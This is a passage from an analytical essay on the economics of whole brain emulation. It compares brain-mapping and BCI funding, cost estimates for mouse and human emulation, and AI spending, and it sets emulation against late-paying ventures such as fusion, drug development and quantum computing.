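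PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32bn of funding for 31 companies that make implants or closely related devices, including money that investors have promised but not yet paid. At least $1.8bn of that dates from 2026. The total is probably too low, because the index covers only selected companies and leaves out some rounds to avoid double counting. For instance, it lists $703m for Science Corporation, which has raised more than $900m.

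Science is also the best example of a brain company with something to sell. *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's latest funding round, in November 2026, valued it at $3.5bn. Its first product, PRIMA, is an implant that lets people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, read letters and words again. PRIMA is available in Germany, and Science is seeking approval in the United States.

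Science bought PRIMA in 2024 from Pixium Vision, a French company that had spent years developing the implant before it ran out of money. Development therefore took longer than the five years between Science's founding in 2021 and its reaching the market. Pixium's shareholders paid for much of the early work and missed the reward, which is the risk Hanson described for the first emulation companies.

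Investors don't insist on immediate sales. Neuralink has raised $1.24bn since 2017, and the only regulatory milestone the index lists for it is a US designation meant to speed up the review of promising devices. Merge Labs raised $252m in January 2026, the year after it was founded. These companies can offer investors a limited goal and a series of tests on the way to it. A trial with a few patients can show whether an implant is safe and does anything useful, and investors can decide after each trial whether to continue funding.

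The comparison with brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) makes it unlikely that emulation is short of money just because investors avoid the brain. But the timing of returns may not be the reason either, because BCIs are also more likely to work, and that alone could make them easier to fund.

PRIMA stimulates cells that still work in the patient's eye and leaves the rest of the processing to the patient's brain, so it does nothing to solve emulation's central problem. Other BCIs contribute more, because better electrodes could supply the recordings that brain modellers lack. But a company that sells cursor control needs to record only enough neurons to control a cursor, and it has to justify the cost of every extra electrode and any added risk to the patient.

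### What by-product income would pay for

Suppose a company earns $1bn a year from a coarse brain model that diagnoses depression. It could spend $2bn on modelling individual neurons, which would bring it closer to emulation. At a 10% discount rate, the investment has to bring in an extra $200m a year to be worthwhile. If it would add only $20m a year because doctors are happy with the coarse model, shareholders will want the company to spend the money on something else, however much the coarse model already earns.

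In general, by-products pay for the next step only if

ΔB > r × C

where ΔB is the lasting increase in yearly profit from taking the step, C is its cost and r is the discount rate. By-products could finance the whole journey if this held at every step. If it fails at an early one, the company has a reason to stop there, unless the final prize is large enough to justify continuing.

Income from by-products could still lower the required prize. The 20-year project that cost $1bn a year needed a prize of $573bn at a 10% discount rate. If it also made $300m a year from by-products throughout, its net cost would fall to $700m a year and the required prize to about $401bn. This holds only if the by-products depend on the emulation work. If the company could make them without it, the owners could close the emulation project and keep the $300m, so continuing the project would still cost them $1bn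 a year.

The table sets out what would make each by-product sell better and how much that would help emulation.

| By-product | What would make it sell better | Help towards emulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping tools and services | Faster, cheaper and more accurate maps | A lot |
| Virtual test animals | Realistic cell chemistry, and results that hold for people | A lot, but at great expense |
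| EEG diagnosis | More recordings from diagnosed patients | Very little |
| Models for surgery | Better predictions from ordinary hospital scans | Little |
| Brain-inspired AI | Faster learning and lower power use | Some, until the useful principle is found |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Safer, longer-lasting implants with better signals | Some, through better recordings |

Brain mapping supports the objection best, because its customers want the same thing an emulation project needs, but those customers have the least money. Hemispheric, Science and Flourish have each raised far more than Eon did in its seed round, and none of them needs a complete brain.

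By-products can also help emulation without funding it. If BCI companies develop better electrodes or a cheaper way of recording, an emulation project can buy that technology later. If outside progress halved the project's yearly cost, it would also halve the required prize. But the timing of this progress depends on demand in other markets, and it does little for problems that no other industry has.

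### Whether partial results would mostly help AI

In 2026, some people who worry about the dangers of AI argued that serious research on emulation would mainly speed up engineered AI.

An emulation has to reproduce many different processes, and some are much easier to study than others. For example, researchers can measure a millisecond-long electrical signal more easily than a change in gene activity that builds up over several hours. So for years they would probably have accurate models of some parts of the brain and poor models of the rest.

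An emulation project would have to wait for the missing parts, while an AI developer could use the parts that worked and fill the gaps with machine learning. The trained replacements would only have to be useful, whereas an emulation's parts must behave like the human originals. AI companies also have more staff and computing power to exploit each discovery, so they would probably benefit first.

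The emulation company would be tempted to fill its gaps the same way. Each trained part could make its product more useful and easier to sell, but less like the person it was meant to copy. After enough substitutions, the company would be selling engineered AI.

An unfinished emulation can be worth little while the research behind it produces something valuable. A learning method taken from the human cortex could be worth billions of dollars in an AI system, even if the emulation project that discovered it still couldn't produce a model able to hold a conversation. The discovery would be valuable mostly to companies developing machine learning.

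If the project tried to keep its partial results secret, it would resemble UberTool, with no sales and little evidence to show investors. It would also have to prevent leaks for many years while employing people AI companies would want to hire.

Supporters of connectomics reply that the argument is too general, because some kinds of brain research would help AI much less than others. They compare a map of the cortex to the list of numbers inside a trained AI model. The map records what one animal has learned but shows only indirectly how the animal learned it. AI developers already have models that know a great deal, and would gain more from a better learning method. Scientists have also studied small samples of cortex in thousands of experiments, so a map of the whole brain might add little to what they know about how the brain learns.

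These supporters expect maps to be much more informative about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce many inborn drives. Those areas contain many small circuits that differ from one another, so studying one reveals little about the others. Understanding these circuits might help people design AI with humane motives, but there is no obvious way to sell that knowledge.

The critics concede part of this. Their argument is mainly about projects that aim for a working human emulation, and they are less sure about projects that only make maps. An emulation that can learn needs the brain's learning methods as well as its wiring. Whoever works out the learning methods will have something that AI companies want. Most supporters of mapping accept this too.

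Nexithon, by contrast, suggests that the fly's success with such simple neurons may mean that, in intelligence, the wiring is harder to develop than the learning method. If so, maps of the wiring could be very valuable to AI developers. But flies feed and groom largely by instinct, so evolution built those abilities into the wiring, whereas people have to learn accountancy. An accountant's connectome would presumably contain that knowledge, but AI companies can already train a model on accounting textbooks for much less than the cost of mapping a human brain.

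So far, little seems to have passed from detailed brain research to AI, as the IARPA programme illustrates. Critics say neuroscience hasn't yet discovered much that AI can use. Flourish will be a better test, since it has $500m and is looking specifically for the learning method. If supporters of mapping are right about what AI developers want, an emulation company has an awkward choice. It can concentrate on wiring, which helps its rivals least but has few rich customers, or it can concentrate on learning, but then its richest customers would be those rivals.

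## What emulation costs, what is spent on it and what is spent on AI

Engineered AI receives far more money than emulation by any count, as step 4 of the argument claims. The size of the gap is harder to establish, because hardly anyone funds emulation under that name. Most of the money that helps emulation goes to neuroscientists who map or record brains for other reasons.

### Who pays for brain mapping

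The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund more neuroscience than anyone else, and their main programme for new research tools is the BRAIN Initiative. The initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives its budget as $680m in 2023, $402m in 2024 and $321m in 2025. The entire fall came from a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, which set the programme's extra money years in advance, so it had nothing to do with how well the research was going.

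The budget recovered to $429m in 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's notice *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). But $195m of that was Cures Act money, which ended with the fiscal year in September. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468m for the following year. If Congress only maintained the programme's regular funding, the budget would drop to about $234m, a third of its 2023 level.

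Little of this pays for anything like emulation. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists the programme's four priorities for the next decade, none of which is to build a working copy of a brain: joining up its databases, developing therapies that target particular brain circuits, understanding the human brain, and exchanging ideas with AI research.

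BRAIN CONNECTS, the part closest to emulation, develops methods for mapping the connections of whole mammalian brains. NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders and stroke, reported that the first round consisted of 11 grants worth $150m over five years, or $30m a year. NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS* records $3.3m for one centre, which will image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a fiftieth of the whole. The NIH's call for applications, *RFA-NS-24-028*, divides the funding into stages. The first awards have to show that whole-brain mapping is feasible, and the agency will then decide whether to pay for another five years to produce the maps.

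IARPA's MICrONS programme mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts its cost at $100m, most of it for the wiring map.

Other contributions are smaller or harder to count. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a detailed study in 2023 of what a mouse connectome would cost. Google Research writes tracing software and helped to map the male fly, but its contributions are engineers and computing, which don't appear in grant totals. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, is trying to make neurons easier to trace. It is a focused research organisation, which gives 10 to 30 people about five years to solve one technical problem that universities and companies have neglected. The Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The Astera Institute has committed more than $1bn over ten years, according to *Funding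 and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, but this is for research, fellowships and investments in general, not specifically for emulation.

Even money for connectomics may take researchers away from emulation. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes the plans of Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete map of a fly's brain. Bock, now at the University of Vermont, wants to offer the same microscopy to biologists who don't have it, for smaller projects that compare samples. That may be the best use of $19m for biology as a whole, but someone trying to build an emulation would prefer that Bock start on a bigger brain.

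### What the yearly totals count

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts worldwide funding for "basic neuroscience" at roughly $0.5bn a year over the past 20 years. That figure can't include everything neuroscientists would call basic, because the BRAIN Initiative alone averaged about $506m a year from 2022 to 2025.

Schons estimates spending over the past ten years at about $8bn, excluding medical research. If both figures are right, the world must have spent only about $0.2bn a year in the decade before. That is hard to believe if the estimates cover all basic neuroscience, but plausible if they count large, named projects and leave out ordinary grants. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* repeats the $0.5bn figure but notes that it has no citation, and mentions $2bn to $4bn as more reasonable. It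 puts spending on all neuroscience at about $30bn a year, most of it for work on diseases.

None of these totals measures spending on emulation, which djbinder guesses is in the "low tens of millions" of dollars a year. The headcount allows a rough check. Schons's budgets assume that an employee costs $150,000 a year, so Zanichelli and colleagues' upper limit of 500 people would cost $75m a year in employment alone. But according to the three-page summary, everyone focused specifically on emulation would fit in a single workshop room. If that means 100 people, they would cost $15m. The guess lies between these two amounts, and $30m a year is a fair working figure.

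### The Human Brain Project

Supporters of emulation have had one very large public project, the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with plans to spend roughly €1bn over a decade. Its best-known goal was to simulate the human brain on a computer, extending the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort begun in 2005 to model rodent brain tissue in detail. The EU project also set out to build databases, supercomputing services and brain-inspired chips for neuroscientists.

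In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to the Human Brain Project's aims and management. The project's leaders then reorganised it around its services for researchers and gave the simulation less prominence. It had spent about €600m by the time it ended in 2023. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, the EBRAINS data platform, the SpiNNaker2 chip and better models for planning epilepsy surgery, but not a simulated human brain. Blue Brain's largest published model covers 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain.

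The project never tried to copy a particular brain from a scan, though critics often cite its record against emulation. It couldn't have, since in 2013 the only complete connectome was a worm's. The modellers had to fill in most of the wiring from general rules about which kinds of neurons connect. The record is better evidence about the effects of funding large computer models before anyone can collect the data to put in them. The budget mostly produced good software and infrastructure. It may also have made the next large grant harder to get, because many people now remember brain simulation as a failed promise.

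### The gap with AI

AI budgets are much larger. djbinder roughly estimates global spending on AI research and development at $100bn to $200bn a year. Spending on equipment is larger still. Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had taken in $115.8bn in its latest quarter, about 93% of it from data centres. That means customers spent around $108bn on Nvidia's data-centre products in three months, excluding buildings and electricity. Much of that equipment serves paying users, so not all of this spending is on research.

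The table compares similar kinds of spending.

| What the figure counts | Emulation or brain research | AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year of research across the field | Emulation: about $30m | $100bn–$200bn | 3,000–7,000 |
| One organisation's research budget, 2025 | BRAIN Initiative: $321m | OpenAI: $19.2bn | 60 |
| One sale of shares to investors | Eon Systems' seed round: $3.5m | Anthropic's public offering: $81bn | 23,000 |

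The first ratio is the most relevant to step 4 but the least certain, since both its figures are rough. The second is more certain but overstates spending on emulation, because most of the BRAIN Initiative's work has other aims. The third compares a new company with a mature one. When OpenAI had nothing to sell, it received about $130m in donations, 37 times what Eon raised in its seed round, which is a large gap but far smaller than 23,000.

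### What each stage would cost

Schons estimates that a faithful model of the brain of an insect or a very young fish, with fewer than a million neurons, would cost about $100m and take three to eight years. A mouse brain model would cost about $1bn in the 2030s, and a human one tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. The mouse and human estimates each assume that the previous step has worked.

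Schons itemises the first estimate, which totals $100m. An initial map with chemical labels costs $1m. The main expense, at $75m, is recording brain activity in 50 animals ($25m) and then mapping the same brains ($50m). A virtual body and some experiments on brain chemistry cost $10m, and the rest is a reserve. Two items have a question mark instead of a price: how connections grow and disappear with experience, and how hormones and similar chemicals alter the whole brain's activity. So $100m might pay for an emulated insect that behaves properly for a while, but nobody has priced one that learns as a real insect does.

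Schons suggests that emulations of bees or mosquitoes could be the first to have real economic value, because bees pollinate crops and mosquitoes spread malaria. The value to the world could be large, but it isn't obvious who would pay. Farmers want pollination, which a model of a bee doesn't provide. To make money from the model, a company would first have to use it to invent something, such as a better mosquito repellent.

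The error margins are very wide. Schons says the mouse and human emulations could easily cost ten times as much, with the mouse arriving ten years later and the human 20 to 50 years later. A human emulation might therefore cost hundreds of billions of dollars and arrive near the end of the century.

Even the central figure assumes that some costs will fall sharply. Multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, at current equipment prices, gives about $100bn for the first human map alone, more than Schons's estimate for the whole emulation. djbinder also estimates about $100bn for scanning a human brain with electron microscopes, but only $4bn for an alternative that swells the tissue in a gel until the connections are visible under cheaper light microscopes. Reaching the lower figure would require combining the best tissue preparation with the fastest microscopes, which researchers have so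 far used separately. The swollen brain would take up about 18 cubic metres and weigh 19 tonnes, according to Schons.

Scanning also doesn't reveal how neurons change with experience. To find out, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure what happens inside them. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100m, and 100 million would cost $5bn to $10bn. Nobody knows whether an emulation would need closer to a million measurements or 100 million.

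### Why a mouse map became cheaper

Wellcome's 2023 study estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200m to $300m, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7bn to $21bn. The whole project could take 17 years.

Proofreading was the largest cost because small errors build up along a neuron. Suppose the tracing software makes a mistake in one slice out of 100,000. A 5-millimetre branch crosses about 167,000 slices that are each 30 nanometres thick, so it would contain 1.7 mistakes on average, and the whole branch would be correct 19% of the time. A person takes 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fly neuron, but a complicated mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and Wellcome's estimate works out at roughly 100,000 person-years of proofreading.

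Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, automates much of this checking. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neuron tracings that people had already corrected, to learn how real neurons branch and bend. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the resulting neuron looks and rejects bad joins.

Schons calculates that this raises proofreading speed from about 800 to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, an 84-fold gain. That would cut Wellcome's estimate of the proofreading cost to between $83m and $250m. The cost is higher when calculated from the brain's volume. Proofreading 500 cubic millimetres at the new speed would take 7.4 million hours, which comes to about $370m at $50 an hour. The two methods disagree because Wellcome's person-years imply a faster starting speed than 800 cubic micrometres an hour, so the true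 gain may be nearer 30-fold.

E11 Bio's method would make most of the checking unnecessary. Its researchers give each neuron a random combination of 20 proteins, then stain the tissue to see which ones are present. If a thin branch disappears in one slice and reappears in another, the software can match the two pieces by their proteins. Twenty proteins allow about a million combinations, so in a mouse brain around 70 neurons would share each one. That shouldn't matter much, because the software only has to tell a neuron from others nearby.

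Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost $200m to $300m with proofreading largely automated, and later ones to cost $50m to $75m each. People involved in E11's work are more optimistic, suggesting several mouse connectomes for $150m in three years. Both forecasts are for a brain 500 times the volume of the MICrONS sample, which people are still proofreading. But even if actual costs are three times as high, the price would still have fallen about tenfold since 2023.

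A mouse emulation needs recordings of live activity as well as a map, and no similar saving is in sight for the recordings. To sample 70 million neurons 200 times a second, an instrument would have to make 14 billion measurements a second. The best microscopes follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, which is one 700th of the required rate. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the ability to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, recording a whole mouse brain is about 40 years away, and recording a human brain is about 85 years away.

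Schons's date for the mouse emulation therefore depends on a workaround. Researchers would record activity in small pieces of many brains, map the same pieces, and train an AI model to predict a neuron's activity from its structure. One group found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength, which is some evidence that this could work. Schons thinks a proper test would cost $50m to $100m and take two to ten years. If the approach failed the test, nobody could build the billion-dollar mouse emulation by any method now available.

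### The bill compared with AI spending

At its 2025 rate, OpenAI spends $100m on research in about two days, $1bn in 19 days and $30bn in 19 months. Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter, $65.3bn, was more than twice Schons's low estimate for a human brain, $30bn. The high estimate, $300bn, equals one and a half to three years of the world's spending on AI research. The industry that funds engineered AI could therefore afford even the high estimate, though it would be a large sum for any investor.

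The timing of the costs also matters to investors. The 20-year project used earlier to illustrate threshold payoffs cost $1bn every year, whereas emulation would cost very little at first and a great deal at the end. Suppose emulating an insect takes five years and $100m, a mouse another five years and $1bn, and a human another 12 years and $30bn, with spending spread evenly over each stage. With a 10% discount rate and a one-in-ten chance of overall success, backers who committed all the money at the start would need a prize of about $579bn.

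Now suppose investors can stop after any stage that fails, and the chance of success is 40% for the insect and 50% each for the mouse and the human. The overall chance is still 10%, but the required prize falls to about $128bn, because most failures would come before the expensive stage. In the earlier example, a test after year 5 only lowered the required prize from $573bn to $319bn.

This makes emulation a better investment than its reputation suggests, provided that success with an insect improves the odds for a mouse. It would improve them less if the insect team relied on recording every neuron, which the mouse team couldn't do. If the mouse and human stages cost ten times as much, the required prize rises to about $1.2tn, even without a delay.

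### What the gap is evidence of

The funding argument's explanation for the gap is the timing of returns, but technical doubt could also produce it. Schons considered emulation absurd in 2023 after seeing Wellcome's figures, and came to think it plausible after a year of research and a fall in the cost of mapping. Neither judgement depended on when an emulation would start to earn money. An investor who shared Schons's 2023 view would have refused to fund emulation even with the prospect of early sales.

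Public funders don't need to make a profit, so if late returns were the only obstacle, governments and charities could have funded emulation. Apart from the Human Brain Project, they mostly haven't, which suggests that doubt matters. However, public funders also like early results. The NIH wants treatments for patients, and IARPA wanted better machine learning. A programme manager who has to show progress within five years has some of the same reasons as a venture capitalist to avoid emulation.

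Low funding causes the shortages of data and trained people, so those shortages are poor explanations for the gap. Researchers have few recordings of whole brains partly because a good one costs so much, and students don't train for jobs that don't exist. Machine learning was once a small field too, and it grew quickly when companies began to pay for it.

Most of the funding gap opened after AI companies had something to sell, as would be expected if the funding argument is right. In 2013, Europe planned to spend about €1bn on the Human Brain Project. A year later, Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400m. At that time, brain simulation could attract as much money as a leading attempt at general AI. By 2025, OpenAI's research budget alone was 60 times the BRAIN Initiative's.

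Language models began to sell at about the time they began to work well, so it is hard to tell whether investors moved their money to AI because of sales or technical evidence. Both probably mattered, but for different parts of the funding gap. Doubt about whether emulation will work can explain why it gets tens of millions of dollars a year instead of a billion or two. It can't easily explain why AI gets hundreds of billions, because very few backers could keep spending that much without income or the near prospect of it.

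Falling mapping costs may provide a clearer test of whether technical doubt or the timing of returns is the main thing keeping investors away. Suppose someone completes a mouse connectome for $300m and shows that structure predicts activity. Much of the technical doubt would disappear, but a mouse emulation would still have few customers. A surge in private investment would then mean that doubt had been the main obstacle, while the timing of returns would be the better explanation if investors still left the funding to governments and donors.

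### How much time money could save

Step 5 is that money makes a technology arrive sooner. This is true of scanning. Wellcome's 20 microscopes would take five years to image a mouse brain, so 100 could do it in one. djbinder estimates that 16,000 suitable light microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, with $1bn to $2bn of components and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue.

Development is harder to speed up. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google have spent more than five years and over $10m recording and mapping the brain of a single larval zebrafish, and needed hundreds of attempts to get a usable recording. More money would let several teams try at once, but each attempt depends on what went wrong in the last one, so ten teams wouldn't finish ten times sooner.

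A simple formula, which engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs on extra processors, shows how much this matters. If a share f of the work has to happen in sequence, and money multiplies the speed of the rest by m, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / m)

Schons's date for a human emulation is about 22 years after late 2026. If the non-sequential work went 10 times faster (m = 10), the project would take about 12 years with half of the work sequential, and about six with a fifth sequential. Nobody knows the right value of f, the sequential share, and it would change if researchers discovered that they had been measuring the wrong thing.

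Most of the 22 years is the time people would need to find out which details of a brain matter and how to measure them. The physical steps are growing neurons, testing the method on mice and preparing a human brain. djbinder estimates that these would take a superintelligent AI with about $10bn of equipment about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Funders can pay for more experiments, but they can't know how many the research will need.

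The field would also struggle to spend a sudden large sum well. djbinder estimates that a billion dollars is 10 to 50 times what the world spends on emulation in a year, but argues that it would buy less than the decade or more of progress this ratio suggests. The Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists, while MICrONS lists about 100 people and the group behind the first complete map of a fly's brain lists about 300. High salaries could attract programmers from AI companies within months, but learning to stain and slice a whole brain without damaging it takes years of practice, and few people can teach it.

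Schons also doubts that AI will remove these delays. AI can speed up tracing and data analysis, but an emulation project has dozens of interdependent steps. Many involve handling fragile tissue, so even a team that traces neurons in a day still has to wait for the next brain.

djbinder's post treats the mid-2040s as the earliest date for human emulation if investment stays at today's modest level. But Schons, whose estimates the post relies on, reaches the late 2040s only by assuming generous funding for the intermediate steps and no major setbacks. At $30m a year, it would take 1,000 years to spend $30bn. Falling costs would shorten that enormously, but today's budget still couldn't produce a human emulation in the 2040s.

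Money matters most at the start. The first billion dollars or so would pay for an insect emulation, a mouse connectome and a proper test of whether structure predicts activity, and the later stages can't sensibly begin without them. Raising the budget from $30bn to $300bn would probably save less time, because by then researchers would mainly be waiting for results.

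## Late-paying ventures that investors do finance

Fusion companies have raised more than $14bn since 2021, and none has yet sold fusion electricity. Drug companies, quantum computer makers and a few AI laboratories have also raised large sums years before they expected to have a product. Step 3 of the argument is only that investors favour early returns, which leaves room for exceptions. But with exceptions this large, a late payoff can't by itself explain why emulation gets so little funding.

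### Fusion power

A fusion reactor heats hydrogen until its atomic nuclei join and release energy. It has close to a pure threshold payoff, because a power plant that uses more energy than it produces has no electricity to sell.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has raised more than any rival. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) puts its total at $4bn and lists pension funds and sovereign wealth funds among its backers. The company is assembling a test machine, SPARC, and plans to supply the grid from a full power plant in the early 2030s. Even if it keeps to that schedule, its first investors will have waited at least 12 years before it sells any power.

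Investors can follow Commonwealth's progress through Q, the energy the fusion reactions release divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Shankland (2026) acknowledges on the company's own blog, in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that only one machine has exceeded a Q of 1. It is a government laser facility in California, and its lasers drew about 100 times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released. A Q above 1 is therefore a long way from cheap electricity, but it means much the same thing on every machine, and Commonwealth has publicly predicted a Q of more than 10 for SPARC.

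Pacific Fusion has written such milestones into its financing. Its backers promised $900m at the start, and the company told NEI Magazine that the money is "unlocked as we achieve predefined milestones". In ordinary staged financing, a company can pass a test and still find no one to pay for the next stage. Simon Woodruff, an industry adviser, says in Fusion Energy Insights' *Pacific Fusion comes out of stealth mode with $900m funding announcement* that the agreed milestones now extend to a Q above 1. Some investors told the outlet that they were unconvinced.

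Demand for electricity is not in doubt. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy power from the fusion company Helion, and Google made a similar deal with Commonwealth in 2025. Early backers may also be able to sell their shares long before a plant opens. Helion (2026) announced a funding round that valued the company at $15.5bn, about ten times the total it had raised. Marshall (2026), in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, reports the industry's first stock market listing. Commonwealth may follow, since its new finance chief is the banker who took the drug company Moderna public, according to Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*.

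Fusion is still short of money. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) summarises an industry survey of 56 companies, in which two-thirds named funding as a significant short-term challenge, slightly more than named any technical problem. On average, the companies thought they would each need $2.7bn to make a power plant commercially viable. If that average held for all 56, they would need about $151bn, more than ten times what the industry has raised. Private investors also arrived late. Governments had funded fusion research since the 1950s, so most of the basic physics was in place before these companies existed.

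### How a drug's payoff becomes a series of steps

A new drug can't go on sale until a regulator approves it. In Phase I, a company tests whether the drug is safe, usually in a few dozen people. In Phase II, it gives the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works and to find the right dose. In Phase III, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

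The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, calculated drug success rates for 2011 to 2020. About 52% of drugs passed Phase I, 29% passed Phase II and 58% passed Phase III, and regulators approved 91% of applications. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering Phase I a 7.9% chance of reaching patients. The successful drugs took 10.5 years on average. Drug startups still raise billions of dollars every year despite the low odds and long wait.

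They can do so because each trial result changes what the drug is worth, and by an amount that buyers and sellers can calculate:

value before a stage = (chance of passing × value before the next stage) / (1 + r)^years − cost of the stage

Suppose a drug would be worth $3bn on the day it is approved. The table uses the trade association's success rates and durations, a 10% discount rate and invented but plausible costs.

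| Stage about to begin | Chance of passing | Years | Cost | Value of the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase I | 52% | 2.3 | $20m | $20m |
| Phase II | 29% | 3.6 | $60m | $97m |
| Phase III | 58% | 3.3 | $250m | $763m |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 1.3 | Ignored | $2.4bn |

By the time the drug is ready for Phase III, its value has risen 38-fold in about six years, before any sales. If the company had to commit at the start to running all three trials, even after a failure, the same drug would be worth about −$124m.

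The owners can turn that rise into cash because large drug companies need new products to replace those whose patents are running out. Pharmasset, a small American company founded in 1998, had a promising treatment for hepatitis C but no drug of its own on the American market. In 2011 Gilead agreed to buy it for $11bn, and Pharmasset's investors made a large profit before the treatment had any sales. Regulators approved the drug two years later, and it earned about $10bn in its first full year on sale.

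Moderna's early investors used the stock market instead. The company listed its shares in 2018, two years before regulators authorised its first product, a Covid vaccine. Investors in an early trial mostly need to believe that someone will want to buy their stake after the next trial. This works because the regulator tells companies in advance what kind of result it will accept, so buyers and sellers can interpret a trial's results in roughly the same way.

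Patents protect what the buyer is paying for. A rival could copy most pills cheaply, but a patent lets its owner keep copies off the market for 20 years from filing. Companies usually file before trials begin, so a drug that spends 12 of those years in development has only eight left when sales start.

### Whether long trials put companies off

If delay discourages investment even in an industry this well adapted to it, that is good evidence for step 3. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) tests for this effect in cancer drugs.

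Nobody can observe how long a project would have taken if no company ever started it, so the three researchers used patients' survival as a substitute. A cancer trial normally has to show that a drug helps people live longer, which takes more time when the patients would have lived for years anyway. They give two prostate cancer trials as an example. A private company funded a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not spread.

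They then divided cancer patients into 201 groups by the organ affected and how far the disease had spread. For each group, they compared the five-year survival rate with the number of trials its members could join between 1973 and 2011. Metastatic cancers, which have spread to distant organs, had a survival rate of about 10% and nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers confined to one place had a survival rate of about 70% and 6,000 trials. About 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across all groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, or 11% fewer after adjusting for the number of patients.

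Delay might not be the cause of this pattern. Treatments for early cancers could be scientifically harder to improve, or dying patients could be willing to pay more. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and immune system. The regulator often accepts a surrogate endpoint for these cancers, which is an early measurement that stands in for survival, such as a return to normal blood counts. A trial can then finish quickly even if the patients live for many years.

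Blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Where survival was poor and a surrogate endpoint would save little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, so they weren't simply easier to study. This is fairly strong evidence that delay itself reduces research.

The decline in trials as survival rises doesn't show that companies are too impatient, because quicker research is better for patients too, and a public funder should also prefer it. The paper therefore compares public and private funders. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and the number of privately funded ones by 13%, so the private decline was about 50% steeper. (The paper reports the difference as 35% because it divides by the private figure.) About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and public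 funders paid for essentially all of them. The sponsor is missing for about half of the trials in the data, so this comparison is less certain than the one with blood cancers.

The study can't show how much of the extra decline comes from impatience and how much from patents. If each prostate cancer drug had received its patent on the day its trial began and gone on sale on the day it ended, the first would have had 17 years of protection left and the second two. A 1984 American law restores half a year of protection for each year of trials, up to five years, which would give the second drug seven years, but even a perfectly patient company would still prefer the first.

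Budish and colleagues estimate that each extra year of delay reduces research investment, measured by the number of trials, by 7% to 23%. Nobody knows whether the estimate holds for other industries or for delays as long as emulation's. If it did, and the reductions compounded over 22 years, a project like emulation would attract between a fifth and a 300th of the investment it would get with no wait. The world spends 3,000 to 7,000 times as much on AI research as on emulation, so even at the highest estimate, other causes would have to account for at least a tenfold difference.

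### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. PsiQuantum, a California company, raised $1bn in September 2025 at a valuation of $7bn, when most of the valuable calculations still needed far more reliable qubits than anyone had built. The company is trying to build a very large machine without selling small ones first. Other companies, such as IonQ, earn some revenue earlier by renting out and selling small quantum computers. IonQ's revenue was $43m in 2024.

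Unlike investors in emulation, investors in quantum computing have a theory of how good the parts have to be. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that if each operation's error rate is below a certain level, engineers can combine many unreliable qubits into one reliable one, and that adding more qubits makes it more reliable. That level is around 1% for one of the most widely used schemes, and in 2024 Google demonstrated a chip with error rates below it. Mathematicians also know some of what a finished machine could do, including breaking several common kinds of encryption.

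Researchers therefore know what fidelity threshold a quantum computer must reach, but nobody can estimate the threshold for emulation. The American defence research agency DARPA also checks quantum companies' plans in stages, to judge whether any of them could by 2033 build a machine worth more than it costs to run. Investors who don't understand the physics can see which companies pass.

### AI laboratories with nothing to sell

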